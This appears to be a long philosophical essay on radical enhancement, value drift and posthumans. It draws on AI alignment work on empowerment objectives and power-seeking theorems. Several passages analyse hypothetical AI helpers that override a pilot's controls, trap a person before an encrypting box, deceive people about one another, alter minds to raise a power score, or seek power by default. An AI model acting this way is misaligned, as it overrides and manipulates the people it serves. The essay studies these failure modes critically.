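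The commenter decided against a research project on human empowerment partly because of this problem. People often want to commit themselves to something and accept the consequences. His examples include environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree during a protest. He concludes that human empowerment is not safe to maximise.

Cannell thinks the result shows little. With other settings, the copilot helped people land by steadying the craft, and machine-learning systems nearly always fail at some settings. He also thinks the game is too short for power and goals to coincide. If the craft had limited fuel, a crash meant death, and a safe landing led to years of further work, landing would be the best way to keep one's options open. The commenter replies that it is hard to say how far ahead the helper should look. The copilot hovers if its horizon is too short, but a helper with too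 long a horizon never lets anyone spend their money.

Cannell's longer mission solves the problem for a pilot who lands in order to go on to other things. It doesn't help a pilot who wants to come home and stay there, or Ana once she can no longer return to the music. The experiment also shows only a helper resisting a person's goal, not rewriting it, because the copilot could override the pilot's controls but had no access to her wishes.

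### Control without understanding

Another commenter on the essay describes a way for an AI to score well while making a person's goals useless. The AI forces her to sit in front of a box that encrypts everything she does, and it uses the output to decide the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different universe, so she has enormous power if power is defined as channel capacity. But she can't tell which action leads to which universe, and she is unlikely to want the result.

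The eight doors in Ana's corridor show why the measure misses this. Suppose the AI uses a secret rule to rearrange the rooms behind the doors before every choice. Each door still leads to a definite room, and anyone who knew the rule could work out from the room which door she took. Her empowerment is still 3 bits, but she now finds her friends only by luck.

The commenter adds that the box could score higher than a world that suited the person, because people often want less power than they could have. She might want others to have some of it, or know that power would corrupt her values. She might also not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typing error.

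Cannell anticipates part of this difficulty. He points out that typing some fairly short sequence of characters online today would give any reader control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Measured by channel capacity, the reader practically has that fortune already, though nobody can work out what to type. He suggests that a better measure would count only the outcomes a person could realistically reach, given the limits of her mind.

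### Counting the goals a person might have

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power is of this kind. For them a goal is a set of states of the world, and a person attains the goal when the world is in one of those states. Their AI system begins with a long list of goals that somebody might have. For each one it asks how likely the person would be to attain it if it were her goal, with a discount for delay. The answer takes account of her mistakes and of what she expects other people to do. The system raises each of these figures to a power, which Heitzig and Potham suggest should be 2, and adds them up. The individual power metric is the logarithm of the total:

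I = log2 (C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Here C₁ is her discounted chance of attaining the first goal on the list, and so on. Squaring the chances gives more weight to high ones, because Heitzig and Potham think that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. The first person scores log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit, while the second, who has a 50 per cent chance of attaining each goal, scores log₂ (0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit.

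The encryption box now scores badly. In the ordinary corridor, Ana can reach whichever of the eight rooms she wants, so she has 3 bits. When the AI rearranges the rooms in secret, her chance of reaching any particular room is one in eight. The squares add up to 1/8, and her score falls to −3 bits. (It can be negative because this sum leaves out the goal of being in the corridor, which she has already attained.)

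The metric also seems to remove Steiner's incentive. The AI doesn't know or guess which goal is really Ana's. If it rewrote her to want nothing but power, it would still measure how well she could reach each room if she wanted to. The result would still be 3 bits, so the AI gains nothing by changing her mind about music.

The AI would also eventually let her give up some power to reach a goal. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that must carry out one of two irreversible orders for someone who sometimes gives the wrong one. The AI has some reason to delay, because she keeps the power to decide while it waits. But it eventually obeys, since otherwise she could not reach the goal at all. If she makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay loses 1 per cent of the value, the AI does best to ask her to confirm the order once and then carry it out. The hovering copilot did not behave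 this way. The calculation assumes that the AI considers only present power, and an AI that also gave weight to later power might wait longer.

So far, only proofs and simple imagined situations support the metric. Heitzig and Potham expect it to miss some important aspects of power, so their AI favours high-scoring actions but does not always take the highest-scoring one. They also combine different people's scores into a total for a population, which raises the problem of deciding who belongs to that population.

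### Which changes of mind would still pay

An AI that gains nothing by erasing Ana's goals also has no incentive to preserve them. If a treatment made her better at getting whatever she might want but happened to destroy her love of music, her score would go up. The AI's indifference to her goals is safer than the hostility Steiner feared, but it doesn't protect them from side effects.

The metric also gives the AI reasons to alter human minds, and the clearest is that more rational people score higher. Suppose that Ana picks the option that serves her goal 9 times as often as she picks any other particular option. If she has too many options, she will often pick a wrong one. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the AI should therefore offer her about 8 options, which gives her a score of 1.3 bits. If a treatment raised the ratio from 9 to 65, the best number of options would be about 64 and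 her score would be 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to improve people's decisions by giving them information and teaching them useful skills. If radical enhancement were possible, the AI would have the same reason to alter their brains.

Much of this would be welcome, since most people would like to make fewer mistakes. But the metric counts every departure from a goal as a failure. If Ana sets out for the library, hears music through an open door and goes in, she has failed under this metric. An AI that made her perfectly reliable might also make her much harder to distract, and people discover some of the things they love by being distracted.

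Habits such as thrift are a less certain case. A treatment that made Ana more careful with money, whatever her goal, would give her more power in later years, which the AI also counts. But the treatment would lower her score by making her less likely to achieve any goal that required spending. Measures based on channel capacity have no such penalty.

Heitzig and Potham also point out that their AI might deceive people about one another. Suppose Ana and her neighbour would both gain from sharing a garden, but each correctly expects the other to neglect it. If the AI convinces each that the other will tend it, both may join in, and both can attain more of their possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for the gap between what people believe about others and what the AI predicts.

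Heitzig and Potham mention a possible middle way, in which the AI gives more weight to the goals that Ana probably has and updates the weights as it learns. This could bring back, in another form, the incentive to change what she wants. Suppose that Ana wants above all to compose a great symphony and has a 20 per cent chance of doing it. If the AI counted only that goal, her score would be log2 0.04, or about −4.6 bits. If it could get her to want a quiet evening at home instead, which she is certain to attain, her score would rise to zero. Unlike Steiner's helper, which would make everyone want power, this AI would make everyone want whatever was easy to get. Its designers could prevent that by fixing the weights according to what Ana wants today, but the AI would then go on serving those goals after she had changed her mind for good reasons.

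## Whether posthumans could keep the values people hold now

Most writers on enhancement consider people who choose their own treatments without an AI helper. They still disagree about whether those people could keep their values. Bostrom thinks they could, and that we may already value some of what posthumans would enjoy. Agar thinks radical enhancement would cut people off from what they care about, giving them a reason to refuse it even if the new life would be better.

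### Values we might already hold

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argues that hoping to become posthuman need not mean giving up human values for alien ones. He draws on David Lewis's theory, which ties a person's values to what she would want to want if she were fully informed.

Suppose posthumans have music so complex that no present human can follow it, and Ana at forty would hear only noise. Suppose also that she would want to want this music if she could hear it properly. On Lewis's theory, her dispositions at forty already make the music one of her values, so a treatment that let her hear it properly would help her get something she values. Bostrom concludes that people can explore posthuman life without giving up their present values. He adds that this doesn't mean favouring posthumans over humans, since the aim is to help humans reach ideals that their biology puts beyond them.

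Bostrom claims only that some posthuman values may be beyond current human understanding, and nobody can yet check which ones are. The philosopher Vaccari argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that this defeats Bostrom's argument, because something unknown can't be a reason to become posthuman. A person who has never tried kite-surfing can still decide to try it for reasons he understands, such as that it is safe and that he likes flying. Nobody can give reasons like these for values that no human can yet understand. Vaccari reports that Agar compared Bostrom to someone ready to buy a house without seeing it.

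This objection seems too strong. Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe in a narrow valley who learn that a vast country lies beyond the ridge. They know almost nothing about it, but its size alone gives them some reason to explore it. That reason holds as long as the explorers can come back, and Bostrom recommends exploring carefully, in small steps. The reason is much weaker for a change that nobody will want to reverse, and the old Ana doesn't want to go back.

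Vaccari also reports Agar's complaint that Lewis's test, as Bostrom uses it, takes values away as well as adding them. Posthumans with a very keen sense of smell might treasure the scent of dog excrement, but it hardly follows that we value it now or should alter our children to enjoy it. A defender of Lewis could reply that the test concerns what the present person would want to want. But Ana can't get to know a posthuman smell, or posthuman music, without new faculties, and the treatment that supplies them might also change her tastes. If it only sharpens her hearing, her later verdict shows what she was disposed to value all along, but if it also makes her like whatever posthumans like, her verdict shows only the treatment's effect. In a real brain, it could be very hard to tell which had happened.

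The same problem affects Bostrom's evidence about what able people want. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom observes that musically gifted people tend to work harder at their music than people with no ear for it. He guesses that they would do so even in solitary confinement, with instruments but no audience. If the most able people still want more ability, it would be odd for further gains to become worthless exactly at the human maximum. Bostrom admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and that gifted people may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with. Even so, the observation counts a little against the idea that greater ability makes people lose interest. But these musicians have ordinary human motives, and we can't assume that those motives would survive a treatment that took people far beyond the human range.

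### Staying the same person

Bostrom also considers whether a human could become posthuman without ceasing to exist. He imagines turning an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn's life may be better, but Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals and personality to live it, so the change might not benefit him. Someone else could become posthuman by gaining abilities while keeping what she already has. Bostrom lists seven conditions under which the case for her survival is strongest, and Ana's two centuries of treatment meet some of them better than others.

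| Bostrom's condition | Ana's case |
| --- | --- |
| The change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones | Uncertain, since she may or may not still be able to enjoy music |
| It happens gradually | Met, over hundreds of treatments |
| She chooses each step freely and competently | Apparently met, with the mind she has at the time |
| The new capacities still let her use the old ones now and then | Perhaps met, though she doesn't use them |
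| She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires | Memories perhaps, desires mostly not |
| She keeps many of her relationships | Barely met, since she sees old friends only when they are useful |
| The change fits her life story and her idea of herself | Met in her own eyes at the end, but probably not at forty |

Of the seven conditions, Ana does worst on those about her desires and friendships, which she would have wanted to keep. But Bostrom doesn't require all seven to be met. He thinks we should judge technological changes no more strictly than migration, a new career or a religious conversion. He adds that every adult was once an infant with very different abilities and feelings, and nobody considers growing up a misfortune. By these standards the old Ana may well be the same person as the young one, so a person can survive enhancement even if she loses many of her values.

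Bostrom accepts that some values give people a reason not to become posthuman. If Mr Bloggs is deeply committed to his wife, and one of her strongest wishes is that he not become posthuman, then doing so could be bad for him even if he enjoyed it. Bostrom considers this a special case, because greater abilities would help people keep most of their commitments. An interest in sleep, by contrast, gives nobody a reason to remain a creature that needs sleep. He also doesn't expect old pleasures to disappear, since someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs.

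### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

A more general reason to expect people to protect their values is that they judge the future by the values they have now. This gave Ana a reason to refuse riches that came with indifference to music. The idea, called goal-content integrity, comes from research on AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most AI systems able to modify themselves would try to preserve their own goals. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the reasoning with a story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows that he would kill people if he took it, and he doesn't want people to die. He would be quite happy with his new wishes afterwards, but that doesn't persuade him to take the pill.

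Humans' values would be fairly safe if they always reasoned this way about enhancement and chose for themselves. But Gandhi's choice is unusually easy, because he knows what he values and exactly what the pill will do, and he gives up nothing he wants by refusing it.

People are often unsure what they value. In a survey that Bostrom describes, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Later in the survey, 64 per cent said it would be worth living that long even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, give up smoking and avoid alcohol and stress. Bostrom suggests that the answers may have changed because the later question sounded more like a real choice. His argument from Lewis also depends on people having values they haven't discovered. Someone who protected only the values she already knew she had might refuse a treatment that would help her discover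 the others.

People are also poor at predicting how they will feel after a large change. Bostrom notes that many able-bodied people think they would rather die than live with paraplegia, while most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. This doesn't show whether their terminal values changed, but it suggests that people can't easily foresee how a major change will affect what they care about. The able-bodied people overestimate the loss, which is a reason not to reject enhancement too quickly.

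People may also find it hard to refuse enhancement. Vaccari quotes a thought experiment in which half of a hundred similar people enhance themselves and win a larger share of something limited, such as jobs. The others then have to enhance themselves to compete, even if they dislike what the treatment does to them.

Gandhi's pill also has no benefits, whereas people would want enhancements for their benefits. Suppose that each treatment doubles the amount of music Ana can take in over the rest of her life, but has a 5 per cent chance of ending her love of music, after which she would hear none. If she wants as much music as possible, the treatment is a good bet, because she can expect 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 times as much. Each further treatment is an equally good bet, but if she keeps accepting them to get more music, her chance of still loving it falls to 36 per cent after 20 treatments and 0.6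 per cent after 100.

Ana could avoid this result if she cared about remaining a music lover as well as about the quantity of music, or if she decided in advance when to stop. Omohundro himself recognised that an agent might sometimes have reason to change its goals. For example, it could deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge that others can see. Goal-content integrity gives people a reason to protect their values, but a large enough benefit can outweigh that reason.

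### What Agar thinks people would lose

In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace humans with "pod people", who feel no emotions and want above all to convert the remaining humans. Davies explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (2016) that Agar doesn't think it is objectively bad to be a pod person. Pod people are satisfied with their lives and glad to be rid of their troubling emotions. But Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards. Gandhi reasons the same way about the pill, though Agar's example doesn't depend on the new values being wicked.

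The pod people, the old Ana and the posthuman in Bostrom's story are all satisfied, but that is no evidence that they kept the values they started with.

Agar accepts more moderate enhancement but thinks radical enhancement would be a mistake, because many values are "species-relative", meaning that they are valuable to us because we are human. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, he distinguishes the goods inside an activity from the rewards outside it. A chess player can win money and fame, which she could also get in other ways, but some goods belong to playing chess as humans play it. A radically enhanced player might win more prizes but lose some of those goods. Agar thinks we can imagine ourselves playing like a human champion, but that this becomes much harder once a performance goes beyond the human range.

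Relationships are Agar's most worrying case. If a woman has a radical cognitive enhancement and her partner doesn't, the activities they used to share may seem too simple to her. She might still love her partner, but perhaps more as an adult loves a child than as an equal. If both have the treatment, Agar thinks their interests are likely to develop in very different directions, so they may still lose what they had in common. He thinks they have strong reason to avoid this even if each would later find a better relationship with someone else.

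Someone about to be enhanced may fully intend to keep her old attachments, but Agar argues that the enhancement weakens the wish to keep them, so her intention can't be relied on to last. He also worries that there would always be a reason for another enhancement. Children leave many of their interests behind too, which Agar finds a little tragic, but their values eventually become fairly stable in adulthood. Someone who kept enhancing herself might never reach that stability.

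### Keeping what we have

Davies compares Agar's position with the evaluative conservatism of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought that existing valuable things deserve some preference over better replacements. For example, we would have some reason not to destroy a beautiful statue to make an even more beautiful one, because the first statue is valuable as the particular thing it is. Enough extra value could outweigh this reason. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher gives the example of a man who loves his dog, Fido, and is offered another dog, Rex, in exchange. Many people would keep Fido even if they believed, as the man does, that they would have an even deeper relationship with Rex.

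Danaher thinks Agar and the philosopher Michael Hauskeller object to enhancement for reasons similar to a conservative's, though neither calls himself one. Agar fears that people would give up the goods within human activities for external ones. Hauskeller complains that enhancement puts something possibly better ahead of something good that already exists. He connects this with ingratitude, and worries that there will always be something better to pursue.

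Danaher reports that Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, who examined what Cohen's view implies for enhancement, discuss a distinction between valuing the valuable and valuing the valued. Valuing the valuable means caring about something for its intrinsic value, while valuing the valued depends on a personal history with it. When new friends replace the old ones from the pub in Bostrom's story, friendship, which is valuable, survives, but the particular friends with whom this person had a history lose their place. Bostrom can count the story as a success and Agar can count it as a loss while agreeing on what happens in it.

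Davies thinks Agar's argument works better without the claim about species. He imagines a young radical who fears that she will become a ruthless capitalist like her father. She has reason to resist that change even though she would still be human. Davies concludes that the strength of such a reason depends on how important the threatened values are to the person who holds them. On his version, people who care little about their relationships, or who dislike who they are, have less reason to refuse radical enhancement.

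### Which treatments would change what people want

Agar's predictions about couples are also open to doubt. Davies points out that intelligence is only one influence on what people enjoy. A music lover might give up Bach for music we can't yet imagine, but she would probably still love music, and a couple who shared that love could keep sharing it. Even if only one of them were enhanced, they could still enjoy sport, sex, food, conversation and travel together. Highly intelligent people often like simple things, provided they also have something more demanding to do.

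Couples in which one partner has dementia provide some evidence about whether a relationship can survive a large cognitive gap. The relationship changes greatly, but Davies says there is no suggestion that it loses its value. He recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because one partner may need the other's care and the person with dementia may be less aware of the gap. A radical enhancement could also create a much larger gap than any we have seen. Davies therefore treats the loss of a relationship as a real risk of cognitive enhancement, but one that a large enough benefit might justify.

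Taking the change slowly might help, because partners could influence each other along the way, but it would not remove the problem. Davies imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics and drift apart over the years, until they stay together only for the sake of the voters. By then they may think their early love was naive, and neither regrets how things turned out. Davies thinks that if they could have foreseen this when they were young, they would have had strong reasons to resist it. Ana's slow and contented change is much like theirs.

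Davies is less worried about enhancements that never end. He compares them to walking along an infinite beach that gets slightly better the further you go. Anyone who always walks on to find a better spot will never sit down and enjoy one, but most people can decide at some point that a spot is good enough. Agar replies that the human pattern of life is more valuable than one that stops at an arbitrary level of enhancement. Davies thinks the important thing is to have some stable period, whether or not it comes at the stage humans now call adulthood. His answer assumes that the walkers keep wanting to sit down. If each step also made them fonder of walking, which is the kind of change Agar fears, they might never stop.

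Agar argues that anti-ageing treatment would make death worse, since people who no longer aged would have far more life to lose. He predicts that they would avoid ordinary outings, such as a trip to the cinema, because of the tiny risk of a fatal accident, and that they would become isolated. They might even prefer smoking to such outings, because medicine could repair the gradual damage from smoking.

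This depends on how long the life is, as some rough figures show. Suppose that a night at a concert is worth as much to Ana as one ordinary day, that going carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that she cares equally about all her future days. If she has 40 years left, the risk shortens her expected life by about 20 minutes. If she has 1,000 years left, it shortens it by nearly nine hours, and she should still go. She would have reason to stay at home only if she had more than about 2,700 years left. Davies adds that people rarely think about small risks in this way, and there is no reason to expect them to start if they stopped ageing.

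Davies's more important reply is that even if Agar were right, these people would not have stopped caring about one another. He gives the example of Petra, who wants to hunt tigers. If she learns that it is illegal, she may decide not to go but still wish it were allowed. Davies calls this an indirect change. If someone convinces her that killing animals for fun is cruel, she no longer wants to hunt, which is a direct change. A woman who avoids concerts because of the risk has changed only indirectly, and she would still go to a safe one. The longer she stays at home, the more she will miss her friends and the more she will value each outing. A radical cognitive enhancement of the kind Agar describes might instead change her directly, so that she no longer cared whether she saw them.

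Davies thinks a conservative has reason to avoid radical cognitive enhancement but not radical anti-ageing treatment. His distinction is useful because people who had either one would look alike from outside. Both would have stopped going to concerts, and both might be guarding their health and resources. But an indirect change might not stay indirect for a thousand years. Someone who had protected her life for centuries might come to want safety for its own sake, as Mill's misers came to want money.

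### Enhancing people to protect their values

People might also need enhancement to keep what they value. Danaher reports that Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu make this point about life extension, which would preserve the value of existing lives, and about drugs that affect mood, which could preserve relationships. A treatment that helped Ana keep loving her friends would then be conservative in Cohen's sense.

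Danaher argues more broadly that automation already threatens several of our current values, and that enhancing people could help protect them. He assumes that we should keep our current values even if others might be better. His example is a surgeon who has spent her life mastering her work and is about to lose her job to a robot. The robot may be better for patients, but she will lose much of what gives her life meaning. If the hospital instead invested in drugs that steadied her hands, reduced her fatigue and improved her concentration, patients might do as well and she could keep working. Danaher also hopes that enhanced citizens could understand and take part in government that relies more and more on algorithms, and that people could still achieve things themselves instead of leaving them to machines.

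One objection is that conservatives should resist automation as well as enhancement. Danaher agrees that this might be ideal but doubts that it is possible. Another objection is that enhancement could damage other things conservatives value, such as gratitude for talents that nobody chose. He replies that people could select treatments that protect those values, and that some trade-offs may be unavoidable.

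Danaher's argument is strongest for moderate enhancements. The surgeon with steadier hands still has a recognisably human job and human motives. But if the robots keep improving, she will need further treatments to keep up, which could eventually take her well beyond the human range. She would then face the risk Agar describes, and might keep her job but lose her reasons for wanting it. Danaher shows that refusing enhancement can also make people lose what they value, so a conservative can't assume that staying as we are is safe.

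### What would replace the lost values

Even if Agar is right that radical enhancement would end many human attachments, it doesn't follow that posthumans would want power instead. His enhanced couples lose interest in simple activities because they prefer more complex ones, and they grow apart because their new interests differ. If everyone came to want power for its own sake, their interests would become more alike. Only the fictional pod people share a single overriding aim.

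Bostrom doesn't rule out the desire for power either, since his story shows only that a happier result is conceivable. Vaccari emphasises that having an ability does little to determine how a person will use it. He borrows from other authors the example of Cynthia, who has unusual empathy and could have been a kind social worker, but uses her empathy to sell nonexistent property to retired people. He also imagines a person whose parents gave him a genius for mathematics, but who would rather drink beer and watch soap operas.

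The difference between losing values and coming to want only power can be measured in bits. Suppose eight goals are equally common among humans, and enhancement replaces each person's goal with one picked at random from eight entirely new goals. Learning what a posthuman wants would then give no information about what she wanted as a human. Agar would be right that people had lost their values, but the population would still have eight equally common goals, or 3 bits of variety. If everyone came to want only power, what a posthuman wants would again give no information about her old goal, and the variety would also fall to zero. Agar's arguments give some reason to expect the old goals to disappear, but no reason to expect less variety.

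## How the time horizon of present values changes the answer

Cannell and Steiner disagree about what happens when a helper plans for the long term. Cannell thinks that the further ahead Ana looks, the less it matters whether the helper serves her power or her goals. Steiner thinks such a helper would never want her to use the power. The question is difficult partly because "time horizon" can mean several things.

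The time horizon of present values can mean how steeply someone discounts the future. If Ana's discount factor is 0.97 a year, a concert in ten years matters to her about 74 per cent as much as one tonight. It can also mean how long she expects to live and make plans, since even a perfectly patient person has no reason to save for a concert she expects to miss. Or it can mean how long today's values should influence what later people want. Ana might leave a fund that has to pay for concerts for ever, or she might leave the money for her descendants to spend as they like. She could care about the year 3000 as much as about this one and still leave her descendants free to choose.

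### Cannell's limit claim

Cannell states his claim most exactly in the comments under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*:

f( Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ) ≈ f( Σ βᵗ V(wₜ) ) as β → 1

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V(wₜ) is how good that state is by a person's values, and P(wₜ) is how much power she has in it. The discount factor β, raised to the power t, reduces the weight of later states. Σ adds up the weighted scores from now into the infinite future. The planning function f returns the course of events that makes a given total largest. So the formula means that as Ana's discount factor approaches 1, the best plan for her power and the best plan for her values become nearly the same.

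Cannell claims this only for a wide class of values, which he thinks includes or overlaps the human range. He grants that it fails for someone who wants to die, and it would presumably also fail for a monk who values having little. Both sides of the formula must concern the same person, and Cannell thinks much of the practical difficulty is in meeting this condition. He adds that the plans converge quickly by human standards, citing experiments in which simulated agents that seek empowerment behave sensibly over short horizons. But sensible behaviour in a maze doesn't show that one plan would suit both a music lover and a mountaineer.

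The formula also applies present values to every future year, from the first to the millionth, because V carries no date. The treatment that would make Ana richer but indifferent to music would raise her future P and lower her future V, and greater patience (a higher β) would give both effects more weight. If such treatments exist, the best plan differs between the two sides of the formula, however close β is to 1.

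### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Cannell says that theorems about convergence support his claim. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known ones, which concern an artificial agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward function lists the rewards, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the largest discounted total. Turner and colleagues ask what is optimal for most reward functions. To define "most", they take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. They count a tendency towards an action if at least as many of these shuffles favour it as oppose it.

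Suppose Ana's corridor forks into two wings. Each has a lobby, with two rooms beyond it on the left and six on the right. She must pass through a lobby, choose a room and stay there. If she is extremely patient, only the room matters, because she will spend nearly all her time in it. For any ranking of the eight rooms, three quarters of the ways to reassign the ranks among them put the best room on the right. If she is extremely impatient, she considers only which lobby is nicer, so the extra rooms give her no reason to go right. Extra options therefore attract patient agents more than impatient ones.

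Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − β)/β) × average of [best discounted total from s − reward at s]

The formula subtracts the reward at s because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor in front turns an endless total into an average per step. If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best of two rooms averages 2/3 and the best of six averages 6/7, so the right-hand lobby has more power. The same reasoning favours staying alive, because death leaves no further choices. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal for a patient player to avoid the ghosts, even if those functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

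These results give Cannell only limited support. A quarter of the possible rankings put the best room on the left, and people with those rankings should go left however patient they are. The theorems concern how many goals favour an action, whereas Cannell claims in his formula that the plan for power approaches the best plan for each ordinary goal. The theorems also don't define power as channel capacity, the measure known as empowerment. Turner and colleagues chose a different measure partly because it gives more intuitive results than empowerment in some situations.

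Patience can even make power useless as a guide. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in a single step, in either direction, its power in one state differs from its power in the other by at most (1 − β) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.999, the difference is at most 0.001. If Ana can always come back, which room she visits hardly affects her long-run power. Power then distinguishes mainly between choices that are hard to reverse, and a change to her terminal values may be one of these. But the theorems don't cover changes to terminal values, because the reward function stays fixed while the agent acts.

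Some of the results apply only when the discount factor is exactly 1. An agent with that discount factor ignores any reward it receives only before settling into its final pattern of behaviour, because a temporary gain doesn't change an endless average. The measure of power changes smoothly as the discount factor approaches 1, but Turner and colleagues leave the connection between what is optimal at 1 and what is optimal just below it to later work. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the approach from optimal agents to many other kinds of decision-maker, since real agents rarely find the best policy.

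In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) shows that an agent's tendency to seek power depends on the kind of power. He considers an agent with randomly generated final goals that must choose between two positions. If one position improves the agent's chances of achieving any goal it might have, as plenty of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. If one position keeps every option of the other and adds some, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. The result is weaker when one position has more options but doesn't include all of the other's.

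Tarsney's example of this has three possible outcomes, say music, mountains and a quiet evening at home. One door gives Ana a 1/2 chance of music, a 1/3 chance of mountains and a 1/6 chance of the evening at home. A second door lets her choose between two gambles, whose chances, in the same order, are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second door offers more power in this sense, yet anyone who prefers music to mountains should take the first. Those who prefer mountains should take the second, but they would have chosen it even with only one of its gambles, so the extra gamble helps only people who would have gone through that door anyway.

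Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney concludes that we often can't rank them by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. He expects convergence to predict more about agents who have a good chance of nearly absolute power. A few posthumans might have such a chance, but the argument is less informative about ordinary members of a posthuman society. Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their goals will not change, and people considering radical enhancement can't assume that.

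### From possible goals to actual people

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems show that artificial agents are dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. It is a further claim that an agent that pursues power would pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control.

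The fear about posthumans requires a different step, from wanting power as a means to wanting it for its own sake, and the theorems don't establish that step either. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean a good position for achieving goals, and Thorstad points out that an agent could seek it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

He also objects to the shuffling. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Listing more crimes he might have committed doesn't make him more likely to want to commit one, either. Upbringing and moral learning produced his values, and a count of possible values leaves both out. The objection is stronger for posthumans than for machines, because posthumans would start with human values. It would be weaker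 if radical enhancement scrambled people's motives until they resembled random draws. Even then, the theorems would predict only that many of these people would want power as a means.

Thorstad's Dreamland example raises a related problem. It replaces an agent's "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep in different ways. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless, provided the agents really would go in. But if agents would see that all the states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want. The thousand lamps that Ana could switch on and off raise the same difficulty for empowerment.

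In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers' judgment. They also often concern agents that have little moral understanding but are supposedly clever enough to overpower humanity. People choosing their own enhancements would start with both judgment and moral understanding, so we can't predict their choices by treating every possible set of values as equally likely, though they might still choose badly.

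### Spending 0.1 per cent a year

Cannell is still right that patient people with different goals can behave alike for a long time. Suppose that Ana's enjoyment depends on the logarithm of what she spends, so that doubling her spending always adds the same amount of enjoyment. Suppose also that her savings earn a steady return and that she expects to live for ever. An extra unit is worth 1/c to her in a year when she spends c. Under the best plan she can't gain by moving a unit from this year to next, so:

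1/c₁ = βR/c₂

Here c₁ is this year's spending, c₂ is next year's, and R is the growth factor, such as 1.05 for a 5 per cent return. If she spends a fixed share s of her wealth each year, her wealth and spending both grow by a factor of R(1 − s). Putting that into the equation gives 1 − s = β, so the best share is 1 − β, whatever the return.

This is how 1,000 units would develop at a return of 5 per cent:

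| Discount factor | Share spent each year | Spending now | Wealth after 100 years | Spending after 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.94 | 6% | 60 | 270 | 16 |
| 0.97 | 3% | 30 | 6,250 | 188 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1 | 119,000 | 119 |
| Pure accumulation | 0% | 0 | 131,500 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.999, Ana looks almost exactly like someone who wants only wealth. After a century she has about 90 per cent of what she would have had by spending nothing, and she is still spending less than she would be with a factor of 0.97. A mountaineer or a sadist with the same discount factor would save and spend the same amounts. But after two hundred years, the 0.1 per cent of her wealth that Ana spends each year comes to about 14,000 units, and what she buys with it depends wholly on her terminal values.

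Similar plans can also differ greatly in value. Ana's plan differs from pure accumulation only in that she spends a thousandth of her wealth each year. By her own standards, however, spending nothing would be infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The infinity comes from the choice of a logarithm, but with other measures too, she saves the rest of her wealth only for the sake of the small share she spends.

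Economists call a related pattern a turnpike, the American word for a toll motorway. Drivers with different destinations may share a motorway for most of a long journey and leave it at different exits. Turner and colleagues mention this work as an earlier study of why certain paths of accumulation tend to be best. The comparison suits Ana better than Steiner's ocean does, as long as she still wants to leave the motorway at her exit.

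Cannell accepts something similar about AI. He expects the plans of selfish and altruistic systems to look very similar at first and to diverge later, perhaps when uploading becomes possible. He calls this probably bad news, because people might be unable to tell which kind of system they had built. Posthumans would be hard to judge for the same reason, since a society that saved 99.9 per cent of its wealth might have lost its old values or might be about to spend heavily on them.

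### Never getting to the concert

The calculation gives a sensible answer because each further unit of spending matters less to Ana than the one before. Suppose instead that twice as much music is always twice as good, and that her discount factor is 0.97. She then needs a return of about 3.1 per cent to make waiting a year worthwhile, and she gets 5 per cent. Spending 100 units now is worth 100 to her. If she waits a year, she can spend 105, which is worth 101.85 today, and if she waits a century, the present value is about 625. Whatever date she picks, a later one is better, but if she always waits, she never gets any music.

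No best plan exists here, so the planning function in Cannell's formula has no output for Ana's values, even though each delay is an improvement by those values. This can happen even if she isn't perfectly patient, as long as returns exceed her discount rate.

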